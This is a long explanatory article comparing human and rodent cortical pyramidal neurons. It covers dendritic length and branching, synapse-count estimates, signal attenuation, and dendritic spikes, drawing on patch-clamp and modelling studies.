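# Distinctive dendritic properties of human cortical neurons

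## What do dendrites do, and why does most of the evidence come from rodents?

Dendrites are the branched extensions on which a neuron receives most of its inputs. In the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer sheet, the main excitatory cell is the pyramidal neuron, named for the shape of its cell body, or soma. Several short basal dendrites spread sideways from the soma, and one long apical dendrite rises from it towards the brain surface. The apical dendrite has a main stem called the apical trunk, side branches called oblique dendrites, and end branches near the surface that form the tuft. A single axon carries the cell's output to other neurons.

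Anatomists number the six layers of the cortex from the surface down. Most human recordings come from pyramidal neurons in layer 5 and in layers 2 and 3, which physiologists usually group as layer 2/3 because the two are hard to tell apart in rodents. In humans, a layer 5 neuron needs an apical dendrite about 2 mm long to reach the surface. Different inputs arrive at different depths. *Local processors* (Hu, Glatz and Palmer, 2026), a review of active dendrites, describes basal dendrites as receiving mainly feedforward sensory input, and apical dendrites as receiving mainly feedback from other brain regions, which carries context.

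Neuroscientists worked out the electrical behaviour of these dendrites almost entirely in rats and mice. Direct recordings from human dendrites began only in 2018.

### From synapse to action potential

A synapse is the contact at which one neuron influences another. At an excitatory synapse, the incoming axon releases glutamate, which opens channels in the dendrite's membrane, often on a small protrusion called a spine. Positive ions flow in and slightly raise the voltage inside the cell for some milliseconds. Inhibitory synapses counteract this rise. The voltage changes spread through the dendrites to the soma and on to the axon initial segment, a short stretch at the start of the axon. If the voltage there crosses a threshold, sodium channels open in a self-reinforcing cascade, and an action potential runs down the axon.

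The simplest model of this process is the point neuron. It computes

y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ − θ),

where each x is the activity of one input, each w is the strength of its synapse, θ is the threshold and f turns the total into an output. Nothing in the formula says where on the cell a synapse sits. Artificial neural networks use almost nothing else, as Hu and colleagues point out, usually with a smooth function for f in place of a hard threshold.

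Voltage falls as it spreads along a dendrite because current leaks out through the membrane. In a long uniform dendrite, a steady voltage V₀ falls to V₀e^(−x/λ) at distance x. The length constant λ is the distance over which the voltage drops to 37% of its starting value. After two length constants 14% remains, and after three, 5%. The length constant is given by λ = √(dRₘ/4Rᵢ), where d is the diameter, Rₘ the resistance of a unit area of membrane and Rᵢ the resistivity of the fluid inside. Because λ grows with the square root of the diameter, a dendrite twice as long must be four times as thick to deliver the same fraction of the voltage, if Rₘ and Rᵢ are unchanged. Real dendrites taper and branch, so a length constant fitted to recordings summarises a whole stretch of dendrite and reflects its shape as well as its membrane.

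Brief signals shrink more along a dendrite than steady ones because the membrane takes time to charge. The charging time depends on the membrane time constant, RₘCₘ, where Cₘ is the specific membrane capacitance, the charge that a unit area of membrane stores per volt. A signal may also shrink more travelling toward the soma than away from it, because a thin distal branch has a high resistance to injected current, while the thick trunk and soma usually have a lower one.

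If dendrites only weakened their inputs and then added them up, a point-neuron model could account for this by giving distant synapses smaller weights, though it would capture the timing of the signals less accurately. The model fails when the effect of one synapse depends on which of its neighbours are active, and dendritic spikes produce this kind of local interaction.

### Spikes that start in the dendrites

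A dendritic spike is a regenerative event. Once the local voltage passes a threshold, channels in the dendrite open and drive the voltage up further. Physiologists classify these spikes by the current that carries them. The durations below come from Hu and colleagues.

NMDA spikes depend on the NMDA receptor, a glutamate receptor. At rest, a magnesium ion blocks the receptor's channel, so current flows only when glutamate binds and the local voltage rises enough to expel the magnesium. One active synapse rarely raises the voltage that much, but several neighbouring synapses active together can, so an NMDA spike works as a rough AND operation on nearby inputs. Current through the unblocked receptors raises the voltage further, which unblocks more of them. The resulting spike lasts 50 to 100 ms and spreads only about 30 μm along the branch.

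Calcium spikes arise in the apical dendrite when voltage-gated calcium channels open. They last tens to hundreds of milliseconds and can spread widely through the cell. In rodent layer 5 neurons, a calcium spike that reaches the soma typically triggers a burst of several action potentials, where ordinary input might have produced one.

Sodium spikes use the same kind of channel as the action potential in the axon. They rise and decay within milliseconds and tend to stay small and local. They can occur in many parts of the dendritic tree because it has sodium channels throughout, at low density. A sodium spike may boost a signal on its own branch without making the cell fire.

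The action potential also travels backwards, from the axon initial segment into the soma and dendrites. It usually shrinks with distance, and it opens calcium channels as it passes. Many theories of learning rely on this back-propagating action potential because it provides synapses with a signal that the cell has just fired. Whether a synapse strengthens or weakens can depend on the calcium signal and on its timing relative to the synapse's own input. Szöts, Tóth and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial characterization of backpropagating action potential-evoked Ca2+ signals*, measured the calcium signal in human layer 2/3 neurons by filling the cells with a calcium-sensitive dye. The signal grew over the first stretch of apical dendrite, peaked 50 to 100 μm from the soma and then declined. They imaged no further out than 263 μm, so they did not measure the signal in the tuft.

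A back-propagating action potential can also combine with input to the distant dendrites. *Modeling the calcium spike as a threshold triggered fixed waveform* summarises experiments in which Matthew Larkum and colleagues triggered an action potential at the soma of layer 5 neurons and injected current into the distal apical dendrite. When the two occurred within about 20 to 30 ms of each other, they set off a calcium spike, which travelled to the soma and produced a burst of action potentials. At the best timing, triggering the calcium spike took only half the usual dendritic current. Such a cell can therefore detect when sensory input at its base and contextual input at its top arrive together, which a single weighted sum of inputs does not capture.

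It is less clear whether such effects matter much in a working brain. Godenzini, Shai and Palmer (2022), in *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity*, describe the single-compartment view of the neuron as long held and debated, and offer evidence against it from the auditory cortex of mice. After the mice learned to fear a sound, calcium responses to sound were larger in the tuft dendrites of layer 2/3 neurons but not in the basal ones, and the cells fired more. That result alone would also fit a point neuron whose tuft inputs had strengthened, so the local spikes are stronger evidence against the point neuron. Researchers also disagree about the size of the relevant unit. Hu and colleagues list proposals ranging from whole dendritic regions to single spines, and provisionally choose the branch. More units mean more operations in parallel, but past some point the extra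 detail may not change what a network does.

### How researchers study living human neurons

Researchers obtain human cortex from surgery. When drugs fail to control epilepsy, surgeons may remove the tissue where seizures start. In a common form of the disease, that tissue lies deep in the temporal lobe, and surgeons reach it by removing part of the middle temporal gyrus, a strip of cortex on the side of the brain. Tumour operations provide similar samples of overlying cortex. Researchers choose pieces away from the seizure focus or tumour, but disease and medication may still have affected this tissue.

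Gidon, Zolnik and colleagues (2020) describe a typical procedure in *Dendritic action potentials and computation in human layer 2/3 cortical neurons*. Their tissue came from 27 epilepsy patients and three tumour patients. It went straight from the operating theatre into an ice-cold protective solution and was transported for 10 to 40 minutes. They cut it into slices 300 to 350 μm thick, as close to perpendicular to the brain surface as possible, so that whole apical dendrites would lie within a slice. Oxygenated artificial cerebrospinal fluid then kept the slices usable for up to 24 hours, and some other laboratories record for longer. Such slices preserve the native arrangement of cells, their gene expression and their activity, according to the review by Tore, Monni and colleagues (2026), *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex*. They do not preserve the long-range inputs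 that these neurons would receive in a living person.

The main recording technique is the patch clamp. The experimenter presses a fine glass pipette against the cell, seals it to the membrane and breaks through, which connects the fluid in the pipette with the inside of the cell. In current clamp, the experimenter injects a chosen current and measures the voltage. In voltage clamp, the experimenter uses an amplifier to hold the voltage as steady as possible and measures the current this requires. A pipette on the soma records the cell's output well, but signals from distant dendrites weaken before they reach it and may not be detected. With a second pipette on the dendrite, the experimenter can inject current at one site, measure the voltage at both and calculate how much of the voltage change reaches the other site.

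Glutamate uncaging gives finer control over the input. The slice sits in a solution of glutamate molecules that are kept inactive by an attached chemical group, the cage. A focused laser pulse breaks the cage next to a chosen spine, releasing glutamate that imitates the input from one active synapse. The experimenter activates several spines one at a time, adds up the responses, and then activates the same spines almost simultaneously. If the combined response is larger than the sum of the individual responses, this suggests local amplification, such as an NMDA spike. The experiment needs only a pipette at the soma, so it is practical on branches too thin to patch, but the voltage in the branch then has to be inferred.

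Compartmental models connect these measurements. Such a model divides a reconstructed neuron into short pieces of membrane and calculates the voltage in each one from the currents through its membrane and the currents from its neighbours:

Cⱼ dVⱼ/dt = Σₖ (Vₖ − Vⱼ)/Rⱼₖ − Iⱼ.

Here Cⱼ is the capacitance of piece j, Rⱼₖ is the resistance between it and a neighbouring piece k, and Iⱼ is the total current that leaves piece j through its channels and synapses. The layer 2/3 model of Gidon and colleagues has 101 basal and 81 apical sections, divided into compartments no longer than 30 μm. To check the model's passive behaviour, they compared its input resistance and time constant at the soma with experimental values. The input resistance, which is the voltage change per unit of injected current, was 39 MΩ in the model and 41 MΩ in the experiments. The time constant was 17 ms in the model and 14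 ms in the experiments.

A model of a human neuron must reproduce recordings from the soma, but a match there is weak evidence about the dendrites, because quite different sets of channels far out in the tree can produce nearly the same response at the soma. A modeller who has only somatic recordings from human cells must therefore take the dendritic channels from elsewhere, most obviously the rodent literature.

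### Why recordings from human dendrites came late

David Prince and Philip Schwartzkroin made the first intracellular recordings from slices of human cortex in 1976, as Moradi Chameh, Falby and colleagues (2023) recount in their review *Distinctive biophysical features of human cell-types*. Beaulieu-Laroche, Toloza and colleagues (2018) published the first patch-clamp recordings from human cortical dendrites 42 years later, in *Enhanced Dendritic Compartmentalization in Human Cortical Neurons*. Those recordings were from layer 5, and Gidon and colleagues published recordings from layer 2/3 in 2020.

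The delay is partly due to a limited supply of human tissue. Few institutions both perform these operations and have a laboratory ready for the tissue, and the samples differ in the patient's age, illness, drugs and brain region. Researchers who work with rats can choose the age and region of every sample and prepare another animal the next day. Even for ordinary whole-cell recordings, human datasets are small. *An in vitro whole-cell electrophysiology dataset of human cortical neurons*, an open collection, holds 118 cells from 35 people. Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues based their first map of dendritic properties on 42 recordings from seven patients and 88 from 22 rats.

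Human dendrites are also difficult to record from. Layer 2/3 dendrites are thin, so Gidon and colleagues had to use finer pipettes on them than on the soma. This raised the access resistance, the resistance between the pipette and the inside of the cell, from 12 to 20 MΩ at the soma to 40 to 200 MΩ at the dendrite. At 100 MΩ, injecting 200 pA of current adds a 20 mV error to the voltage reading unless the experimenter corrects for it, and many of the signals of interest are no larger than that. Layer 5 dendrites are about 2 mm long, so slicing often cuts them short, a problem that *Diversity amongst human cortical pyramidal neurons revealed via their sag currents* describes as common and unavoidable. Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues nevertheless recorded as far as 1,834 μm from the soma.

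Supply has improved since then, but Peng and Mittermaier (2026), in *DuBois-Reymond prize lecture 2024*, still describe the physiology of neurons and synapses as well established in rodents and less so in humans. When Fişek and Häusser (2020) wrote *Are Human Dendrites Different?*, no one had recorded from human dendrites inside a working brain, and they expected serious practical and ethical difficulties in doing so.

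Models built from rodent neurons could miss a little or a lot about human ones. Early recordings from human somas, as Fişek and Häusser note, suggested that human neurons work much like those of other mammals, in which case a rodent model with a few adjusted numbers might be enough. But a human dendrite could also isolate its inputs more strongly, amplify them under different conditions or produce a kind of spike that the rodent model lacks. An estimate of the brain's computing capacity based on the rodent cell would then repeat the error across billions of neurons. Researchers knew that human neurons are bigger long before anyone patched a human dendrite.

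## How much larger are human dendritic trees?

A pyramidal neuron in human layer 2/3 has two to three times as much dendrite as one in a mouse, and it branches in a different pattern. To measure a dendritic tree, anatomists fill a living cell in a brain slice with a marker molecule through a patch pipette, stain the slice, and trace every branch in three dimensions under a microscope. The total dendritic length is the sum of the traced lengths.

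Early comparisons relied on partial tracings, according to Schmidt and Polleux (2022) in *Genetic Mechanisms Underlying the Evolution of Connectivity in the Human Cortex*. In *Dendritic and Axonal Architecture of Individual Pyramidal Neurons across Layers of Adult Human Neocortex*, Mohan, Verhoog and colleagues (2015) traced the complete dendrites of 91 neurons from surgically removed human temporal cortex. The cells from layers 2 and 3 had about three times the dendritic length of temporal cortex neurons from mice and macaques. Every part of the tree was longer, the outer segments most of all, but only the basal and oblique dendrites had more branch points. Mohan and colleagues found no correlation between the shape of the cells and the cause, severity or duration of the patients' disease.

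They also ran a cluster analysis that grouped the cells by shape, without using species as an input. It placed 88% of the human layer 2 and 3 neurons in clusters of their own and grouped the mouse and macaque neurons together. Cortical thickness would not predict this grouping, since macaque temporal cortex (about 2.3 mm) is closer in thickness to that of humans (2.8 mm) than to that of rodents (1.0 mm). But the macaque tracings came from an earlier study by another group, so differences in staining and tracing may have contributed to the result.

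In *Comprehensive Morpho-Electrotonic Analysis Shows 2 Distinct Classes of L2 and L3 Pyramidal Neurons*, Deitcher, Eyal and colleagues (2017) measured 32 anatomical features of 60 human neurons and found that 18 increased with the cell's depth below the brain surface. The dendritic surface area averaged about 36,000 μm², with a standard deviation of half that. They distinguished two classes by the shape of the apical dendrite, slim-tufted and profuse-tufted, and the profuse-tufted cells tend to fire at higher rates. They also found that the last, unbranched stretches of the basal dendrites are particularly long, which they think gives each cell room for many separate processing units.

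The largest comparison, *Of mice and men* (Kanari, Shi and colleagues, 2025), pooled 235 human and 38 mouse layer 2/3 neurons, all from temporal cortex. Total dendritic length was 11.6 ± 5.5 mm in the human cells and 5.5 ± 2.2 mm in the mouse cells (mean ± standard deviation). The human apical dendrites were 2.4 times as long as the mouse ones, and the basal dendrites were 1.9 times as long. The human cells averaged about 115 branches, against 82 in the mouse, so the doubling of length comes from about 1.4 times as many branches, each about 1.5 times as long. Many of the human tracings come from the same Amsterdam laboratory that supplied the two earlier studies, so the three results are not independent.

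### Why the ratio varies

| Cells compared | Human (mm) | Mouse (mm) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2/3 pyramidal, temporal cortex in both (Kanari and colleagues) | 11.6 | 5.5 | 2.1 |
| Layer 2/3 pyramidal, human temporal and mouse visual cortex | 10.4 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| Hippocampus, area CA3 | 12.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 |
| Hippocampus, area CA1 | 18.6 | 3.7 | 5.0 |

The visual cortex comparison in the table comes from *Comparing the Electrophysiology and Morphology of Human and Mouse Layer 2/3 Pyramidal Neurons* (Mihaljević, Larrañaga and Bielza, 2021), which used 42 human and 21 mouse neurons from a public database. Its human average is only 10% lower than that of Kanari and colleagues, but its mouse average is 40% lower. The choice of mouse cells therefore accounts for most of the gap between a twofold and a threefold difference. Visual cortex neurons may be smaller, although Mihaljević and colleagues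 cite work that found no difference in basal dendrites between the visual and prefrontal cortex of mice. Differences in how laboratories stain and trace cells could also produce such a gap.

In primates, the cortical region matters more. *Pyramidal Neurons Are Not Generalizable Building Blocks of Cortical Networks*, a review of layer 3 neurons, describes a steep increase in dendritic size from the primary visual cortex to the lateral prefrontal cortex of the rhesus monkey. *Key morphological features of human pyramidal neurons*, which covers more than 200 cells, reports that human cells are also larger in the temporal cortex than in the primary visual cortex. Surgical samples come mostly from the temporal lobe, so a two- or threefold ratio measured there may be too high for the human cortex as a whole.

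The ratio also depends on the depth of the sampled cells. Layers 2 and 3 together are 1,070 μm thick in the human temporal cortex and 235 μm in the mouse. Human neurons grow larger towards the bottom of these layers and mouse neurons do not, so a sample with many deep human cells gives a higher ratio. In the 2023 preprint of *Of mice and men*, Kanari and colleagues accounted for this by pairing cells from matching depths before comparing branching patterns.

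In the hippocampus, which lies below the cortex proper, the size difference depends heavily on which rodent is compared with humans. In figures that Tore and colleagues collected, human pyramidal neurons in area CA1 have five times the total dendritic length of those in mice but only 1.4 times that of those in rats. In the neighbouring area CA3, human cells have 1.9 times the length of mouse cells and 1.7 times that of rat cells. A human-to-mouse ratio is therefore a poor guide to the size difference between human and rat cells.

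Slicing probably removes more branches from human cells than from mouse cells. The Amsterdam laboratory cut slices 350 μm thick from both species. In the data of Mihaljević and colleagues, basal trees were on average 423 μm across in humans and 227 μm in mice, so a slice of that thickness can hold an average mouse tree if it is well centred, but not an average human one. The measured human lengths and the human-to-mouse ratios are therefore probably somewhat low.

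### More than a scaled-up mouse neuron

If a human neuron were an enlarged mouse neuron, multiplying every distance in the mouse neuron by the same factor would produce the human one. Kanari and colleagues tested this with the topological morphology descriptor, a method that reduces a dendritic tree to a list of branches. For each branch, the list gives the distance from the soma to the fork where the branch starts (b) and to the branch's tip (t). At a fork, the path that reaches further from the soma counts as a continuation of the existing branch, and the other counts as a new branch.

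Each branch then becomes a point (b, t) on a plane. Blurring the points and summing them over all the cells of one species gives a map of where their branches typically start and end. Enlarging a neuron by a factor α moves every point from (b, t) to (αb, αt). Kanari and colleagues searched for the α that brought the mouse map closest to the human one. They repeated the search with separate factors for forks and tips, so that (b, t) became (αb, βt). Neither scaling reproduced the human map.

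Human neurons have many branches that start close to the soma and still reach far out. Uniformly enlarging a mouse neuron does not produce these, because it moves the starting points outwards too. For example, if a mouse branch starts 50 μm from the soma and ends at 150 μm, doubling the neuron's dimensions moves the start to 100 μm and the end to 300 μm. The two-factor version can in principle extend a branch while keeping its start close to the soma, but no single pair of factors fitted the whole population.

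The human excess was largest 200 to 500 μm from the soma. Mouse dendrites reach only 349 μm on average, so part of the excess at those distances is due to size alone. The scaling tests allow for this and are better evidence of a difference in shape, but they do not rule out a scaling law whose factor changes along the dendrite. The result agrees with Mohan and colleagues' finding of extra branch points on the basal and oblique dendrites, many of which lie near the soma. Kanari and colleagues saw a similar pattern in layer 5 and in CA1, though they had only eight mouse cells from layer 5.

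Human dendrites are also almost twice as thick as mouse dendrites near the soma, but about equally thick beyond 150 μm from it. The extra thickness and length both affect how well signals travel.

Longer dendrites do not always branch more. *Structural and functional specializations of human fast-spiking neurons support fast cortical signaling* covers inhibitory interneurons, whose mostly local axons dampen the activity of neighbouring cells. Median total dendritic length was 3.5 mm in 16 human cells and 2.1 mm in 43 mouse cells, but the human trees were less complex. Dense branching near the soma is much more pronounced in pyramidal neurons.

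### Sparser neurons in more complex networks

Human temporal cortex has about 25,700 neurons per cubic millimetre, compared with about 137,600 in mouse temporal cortex. Kanari and colleagues calculate that a pyramidal neuron's nearest pyramidal neighbour is about 21 μm away in humans and 11.5 μm away in mice.

To find out, the researchers built computer models of cortical layers 2 and 3 in humans and mice. The human model had 10,621 pyramidal neurons and 4,503 interneurons, and the mouse model had 14,377 and 2,724. After repairing branches lost in slicing, they filled the models with slightly altered copies of about 500 traced cells. They counted a possible connection wherever an axon came within 2 μm of a dendrite, then deleted possible connections at random until about 4% of all cell pairs remained connected in each model.

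Their measure of complexity was the directed simplex, a group of neurons in which every pair is connected and all the connections follow one order, from a single source neuron to a single final one. A simplex of dimension n contains n + 1 neurons. Among the pyramidal neurons, the largest simplices had dimension 12 in the human model and 9 in the mouse model, and the human model had about three times as many simplices overall. The human model had larger and more numerous simplices even though its average pyramidal neuron received connections from fewer other pyramidal neurons (538, versus 712 in the mouse model).

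To separate the possible causes, a hybrid model combined human layer thickness, cell density and axons with mouse dendrites enlarged to the human total length. For pyramidal neurons, the number and size of its simplices closely matched those of the mouse model. In these models, the extra complexity therefore comes from the branching pattern of human dendrites, and neither their length nor the spacing of the cells is enough to produce it.

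The models show which connections the cells' shapes would allow, but not which ones exist. Real axons connect selectively to the dendrites they pass, whereas Kanari and colleagues deleted connections at random. The human tracings also lack much of their axons. Another concern is that the number of incoming connections varied more, relative to its average, among the human pyramidal neurons than among the mouse ones. A few highly connected cells can create many simplices, and some of this variation could come from uneven cutting of the original cells.

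Kanari and colleagues also argue that more branches let a single neuron store more. Their formula counts the distinguishable ways of assigning inputs to synapses. Suppose a neuron has four synapses and three possible inputs, each of which can be used more than once. If the cell just adds up its synapses, only the totals matter, and there are 15 distinguishable arrangements. If the synapses sit two on each of two branches that respond nonlinearly, each branch has 6 possible combinations and the pair has 21. The formula assumes that the branches work as separate units, which anatomy cannot establish. It also depends on the number of synapses, and a longer tree does not necessarily have more of them.

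### Does a larger tree mean more synapses?

A human layer 2/3 neuron is often said to receive up to 30,000 excitatory synapses. *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex*, a review from December 2025, gives a range of 20,000 to 30,000, against about 10,000 in rodents, and attributes the human range to computational modelling. Schmidt and Polleux put the average mouse layer 2/3 neuron at 7,000 excitatory synapses and cite estimates that humans have three to four times as many, which would be 21,000 to 28,000. None of these human figures comes from counting every synapse on a neuron.

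The figure would require synapses to be twice as dense on human dendrites as on mouse dendrites. A human tree of 11.6 mm with 30,000 synapses would have 2.6 per micrometre, while a mouse tree of 5.5 mm with 7,000 would have 1.3. Most excitatory synapses sit on spines, so spine counts can be used to check this. Schmidt and Polleux report that human dendrites have up to 40% more synapses per segment than those of mice, macaques or chimpanzees. A 40% higher density on a tree 2.1 times as long gives about three times as many synapses, close to the low end of their estimate.

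Estimates from electron microscopy are very different. Loomba and colleagues (2022), in *Connectomic comparison of mouse and human cortex*, imaged small blocks of human, macaque and mouse cortex in enough detail to identify individual synapses, and traced the dendrites and axons running through them. Kanari and colleagues cite their densities as 0.88 synapses per micrometre of dendrite in humans and 2.15 in mice. The totals are about 15,000 synapses per human pyramidal neuron and 12,000 per mouse neuron, so a human cell would have only a quarter more synapses, spread over a much longer tree.

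The totals depend on dendrite length as well as synapse density. At 0.88 synapses per micrometre, 15,000 synapses need 17 mm of dendrite, about 50% more than the 11.6 mm average that Kanari and colleagues traced. Using their average lowers the human total to about 10,000, slightly below the mouse total. Cut branches could explain much of the difference between the two lengths, so the electron-microscope data fit anything from no increase over the mouse to a modest one.

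Estimating synapses per neuron without using dendritic length gives higher totals. Older anatomical work, which Kanari and colleagues also use, found 1.18 billion synapses per cubic millimetre of human cortex and 2.66 billion in the mouse. Dividing by the number of neurons in the same volume gives about 46,000 synapses per human neuron and 19,000 per mouse neuron. These averages include inhibitory synapses and interneurons, and some of the synapses belong to dendrites that rise from deeper layers. The human average is 2.4 times the mouse average, close to the doubling that *Genes, Cells and Brain Areas of Intelligence*, a 2019 review, cites from the same line of work.

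| Basis of the estimate | Synapses per human neuron | Synapses per mouse or rodent neuron | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range from modelling (*Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex*) | 20,000–30,000 | about 10,000 | 2–3 |
| Published estimates (Schmidt and Polleux) | 21,000–28,000 | 7,000 | 3–4 |
| Synapses per volume divided by neurons per volume | 46,000 | 19,000 | 2.4 |
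| Electron microscopy (Loomba and colleagues, as cited by Kanari and colleagues) | 15,000 | 12,000 | 1.25 |
| The same densities on the traced lengths | 10,000 | 12,000 | 0.9 |

The sources agree that human dendrites are longer, but disagree about whether synapses are denser or sparser along them. Differences between samples may explain some of this disagreement. Spine density varies between cortical regions, and humans continue to lose synapses into their twenties, so a patient's age matters. The dendrites in a small block of tissue may also not be typical of the whole tree. It is unclear whether such differences are large enough to explain why density was 40% higher in one case and 60% lower in another.

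Another electron-microscope comparison also found that macaque neurons in layer 2/3 of the visual cortex had two to five times fewer synapses than mouse neurons, as UChicago Medicine reported in *Contrary to expectations, study finds primate neurons have fewer synapses than mice*. This supports the view that primate neurons don't necessarily have more synapses than mouse neurons. But the result is weak evidence about the human temporal cortex, because macaque pyramidal neurons are smallest and have the fewest spines in the primary visual cortex.

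Given this spread, 30,000 is better treated as a high estimate than a measurement, and a total near 15,000 is also plausible. The strength of a neuron's input depends on more than the number of synapses. Human spines are longer and larger in volume than rodent ones, which suggests more receptors at each synapse.

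## Are distant inputs more isolated in human layer 5 neurons?

A synapse in the tuft of a human layer 5 neuron can be nearly 2 mm from the soma. How much of its signal reaches the soma depends on how fast voltage decays along the dendrite, whether dendritic spikes regenerate the signal on the way, and how many ion channels the membrane contains.

### How voltage falls with distance

The length constant λ determines how much of a steady voltage remains at a distance x along a long uniform dendrite:

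V(x) = V(0)·exp(−x/λ), with λ = √((d/4)(Rₘ/Rₐ)).

V(0) is the starting voltage, d the diameter, Rₘ the membrane resistance and Rₐ the internal resistivity, written as Rᵢ in the earlier formula.

Current can flow along the inside of the dendrite, against a resistance of 4Rₐ/(πd²) per unit length, or leak out through the membrane, where a unit length has a resistance of Rₘ/(πd). Dividing the membrane term by the internal term gives λ². Thickening the dendrite lowers both resistances, but the internal one falls faster, so the signal travels further.

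For a dendrite 2 µm thick, with Rₘ = 20,000 Ω·cm² and Rₐ = 150 Ω·cm, λ is about 816 µm. A steady voltage therefore falls to 54% of its initial value after 500 µm, 29% after 1,000 µm, and 11% after 1,800 µm, which is roughly the distance from a human tuft to the soma.

Real dendrites end, branch and join larger structures, and whatever lies beyond a stretch of dendrite draws current from it. Suppose the far end opens into something with B times the conductance (the inverse of resistance) of an endless dendrite of the same kind. The fraction of the voltage that arrives is then

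V(x)/V(0) = 1/(cosh(x/λ) + B·sinh(x/λ)).

With B = 1, this formula reduces to the earlier exponential. With B = 0, which represents a sealed tip, 84% of the voltage remains after 500 µm of the example dendrite. With B = 4, which could represent a soma with many basal dendrites, only 26% remains. The same stretch of dendrite can therefore transmit voltage much better toward a sealed tip than toward the soma.

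The membrane is not uniform either. Open ion channels lower Rₘ where they are dense, and voltage-gated channels change the current as the signal passes. Researchers therefore can't use anatomy alone to determine how isolated a distant dendrite is, and have to record from it directly with a pipette.

### Signal loss in human and rat dendrites

Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues placed two pipettes on the same layer 5 neuron, either on the soma and the apical dendrite or at two points along the dendrite, and measured how much the signal weakened in each direction. The human tissue came from the temporal lobes of epilepsy patients aged 20 to 42, and the rat tissue from the temporal association cortex of adult animals.

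| Measurement | Rat | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at which a steady voltage halves, towards the soma | 453 µm (17 recordings, 9 rats) | 456 µm (16 recordings, 4 patients) |
| The same, away from the soma | 277 µm (19 recordings, 10 rats) | 533 µm (15 recordings, 3 patients) |
| Distance at which a brief synapse-like signal halves, towards the soma | 408 µm (13 recordings, 8 rats) | 417 µm (11 recordings, 2 patients) |
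| The same, away from the soma | 474 µm (14 recordings, 9 rats) | 683 µm (10 recordings, 2 patients) |
| Median input resistance of distal dendrites | 15.7 MΩ (72 recordings, 19 rats) | 35.1 MΩ (26 recordings, 7 patients) |

Signals travelling towards the soma fade at the same rate per micrometre in rat and human neurons, but human inputs are more isolated because they start further away. In Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues' models, the apical dendrite first forks 500 µm from the soma in the rat and 1,250 µm from it in the human. If voltage fell exponentially at the measured rates, 47% of a steady voltage would reach the soma from the rat fork and 15% from the human one. These percentages are approximate because the researchers fitted a logistic curve to their data, not an exponential.

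A signal travelling away from the soma goes almost twice as far in a human dendrite as in a rat dendrite before it halves. But the human dendrite is 2.5 times as long, so the signal would have to travel about 690 µm before halving to reach the same relative position as in the rat. The measured distance is 533 µm.

The two directions differ because the dendrite and soma have different input resistances. In a cell with a linear membrane, a current injected into the dendrite changes the voltage at the soma by as much as the same current injected at the soma changes the voltage in the dendrite. The ratio of this voltage change to the injected current, Rₜ, is therefore the same in both directions. The fraction of a dendritic voltage that reaches the soma is Rₜ divided by the dendrite's input resistance, and the fraction of a somatic voltage that reaches the dendrite is Rₜ divided by the soma's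 input resistance. A high input resistance in the dendrite therefore lowers the fraction that reaches the soma by increasing the local dendritic voltage, without lowering the voltage at the soma.

Attenuation alone thus overstates how much influence a distant human synapse loses. Given the median input resistances and percentages above, a steady current of 100 pA at the rat fork would raise the voltage by 1.6 mV locally and about 0.7 mV at the soma. At the human fork, the same current would raise it by 3.5 mV locally and about 0.5 mV at the soma. By this rough estimate, the human signal at the soma is about 30% smaller, even though the fraction of the local voltage change that reaches the soma is less than a third of the rat's.

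The brief signals in the table, which imitate the current from a single synapse, show the same pattern as the steady ones. Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues also found the same specific membrane capacitance in both species, although others have reported a lower value for human layer 2/3 neurons.

To limit differences in handling, the researchers cut slices from both species with the same equipment and solutions. They also kept some rat tissue in the transport cooler for 25 minutes to imitate the trip from the hospital, and this storage did not change the properties of the dendrites. They could not match the patients' epilepsy or medication in the rats, and the human figures for steady attenuation come from three or four people.

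### Dendritic spikes that die out before the soma

In rats, dendritic spikes make passive losses matter less by carrying distant signals to the soma. When Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues injected enough current into a rat dendrite 536 µm from the soma, it triggered a broad dendritic spike and a burst of action potentials at the soma. At a comparable site in a human neuron, 1,256 µm from the soma, current also triggered dendritic spikes, but they failed on the way to the soma. Across 57 rat and 34 human recordings, the human spikes were briefer and had a smaller area under their voltage curve.

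Distal dendrites in the two species needed about the same current to produce a spike. A given current changes the voltage more than twice as much in a human dendrite, so the voltage there probably has to move further from rest before the dendrite spikes. This suggests that the human membrane is less excitable.

Human cells also burst less when the current went into the soma. The researchers recorded from 70 rat and 39 human somas and raised the current until each cell just began to fire. At that current, most of the rat neurons but few of the human neurons fired a burst, defined as action potentials at more than 150 per second.

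Human dendrites might contain different channels from rat dendrites, or the two ends of a human cell might be too far apart to reinforce each other. To decide between these explanations, the researchers electrically isolated the two ends of rat neurons from each other. In six recordings, they used voltage clamp to keep the soma from firing while they injected current into the dendrite. The rat's dendritic spikes became narrower and matched human ones in width, area and speed of rise. In eight other recordings, they clamped the dendrite about 380 µm from the soma and injected current into the soma. The cells still fired, but no longer in bursts.

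The broad spike and the burst therefore depend on each other in the rat. A dendritic spike triggers action potentials at the soma, which travel back into the dendrite and prolong the dendritic spike. This loop did not start in the human cells. The experiment shows that separation is enough to make rat neurons behave like human ones. It is weaker evidence that separation is the cause in humans, because no one tried restoring the connection in a human cell.

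### A longer dendrite with thinly spread channels

Length alone may not isolate distant inputs. Schmidt and Polleux cite work on layer 5 neurons in mouse visual cortex, where cells with longer apical dendrites are more excitable and carry back-propagating action potentials better. A long dendrite with many ion channels can renew a signal that would fade in a passive one.

Beaulieu-Laroche and colleagues examined this with two versions of a simulated rat neuron, each with its apical dendrite lengthened 2.5 times. The "stretched" version kept the same total number of channels, so each patch of membrane held fewer. Its dendritic spikes failed to make the soma fire, as in the human recordings. In the "scaled" version, the researchers added channels to keep the density constant. Dendritic spikes then triggered action potentials, and action potentials at the soma engaged the dendrite, much as in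 the original rat model. The simulated cells had only a soma, a short axon and one apical dendrite that forked twice, with no basal or oblique branches. In these simplified cells, the human behaviour required both the extra length and the lower channel density.

The researchers tested the stretched model's prediction on HCN channels. More of these channels open when the voltage drops below rest, but enough are open at rest to leak current and lower the input resistance. After recording from a distal dendrite, the researchers pulled away a patch of its membrane on the end of the pipette and measured the HCN current through it. The median was 13.1 pA in 56 patches from eight rats and 4.6 pA in 34 patches from two patients. The human value is close to the 5.2 pA that the stretched model predicts, which is the rat value divided by 2.5. Fewer open channels would also explain the higher input resistance.

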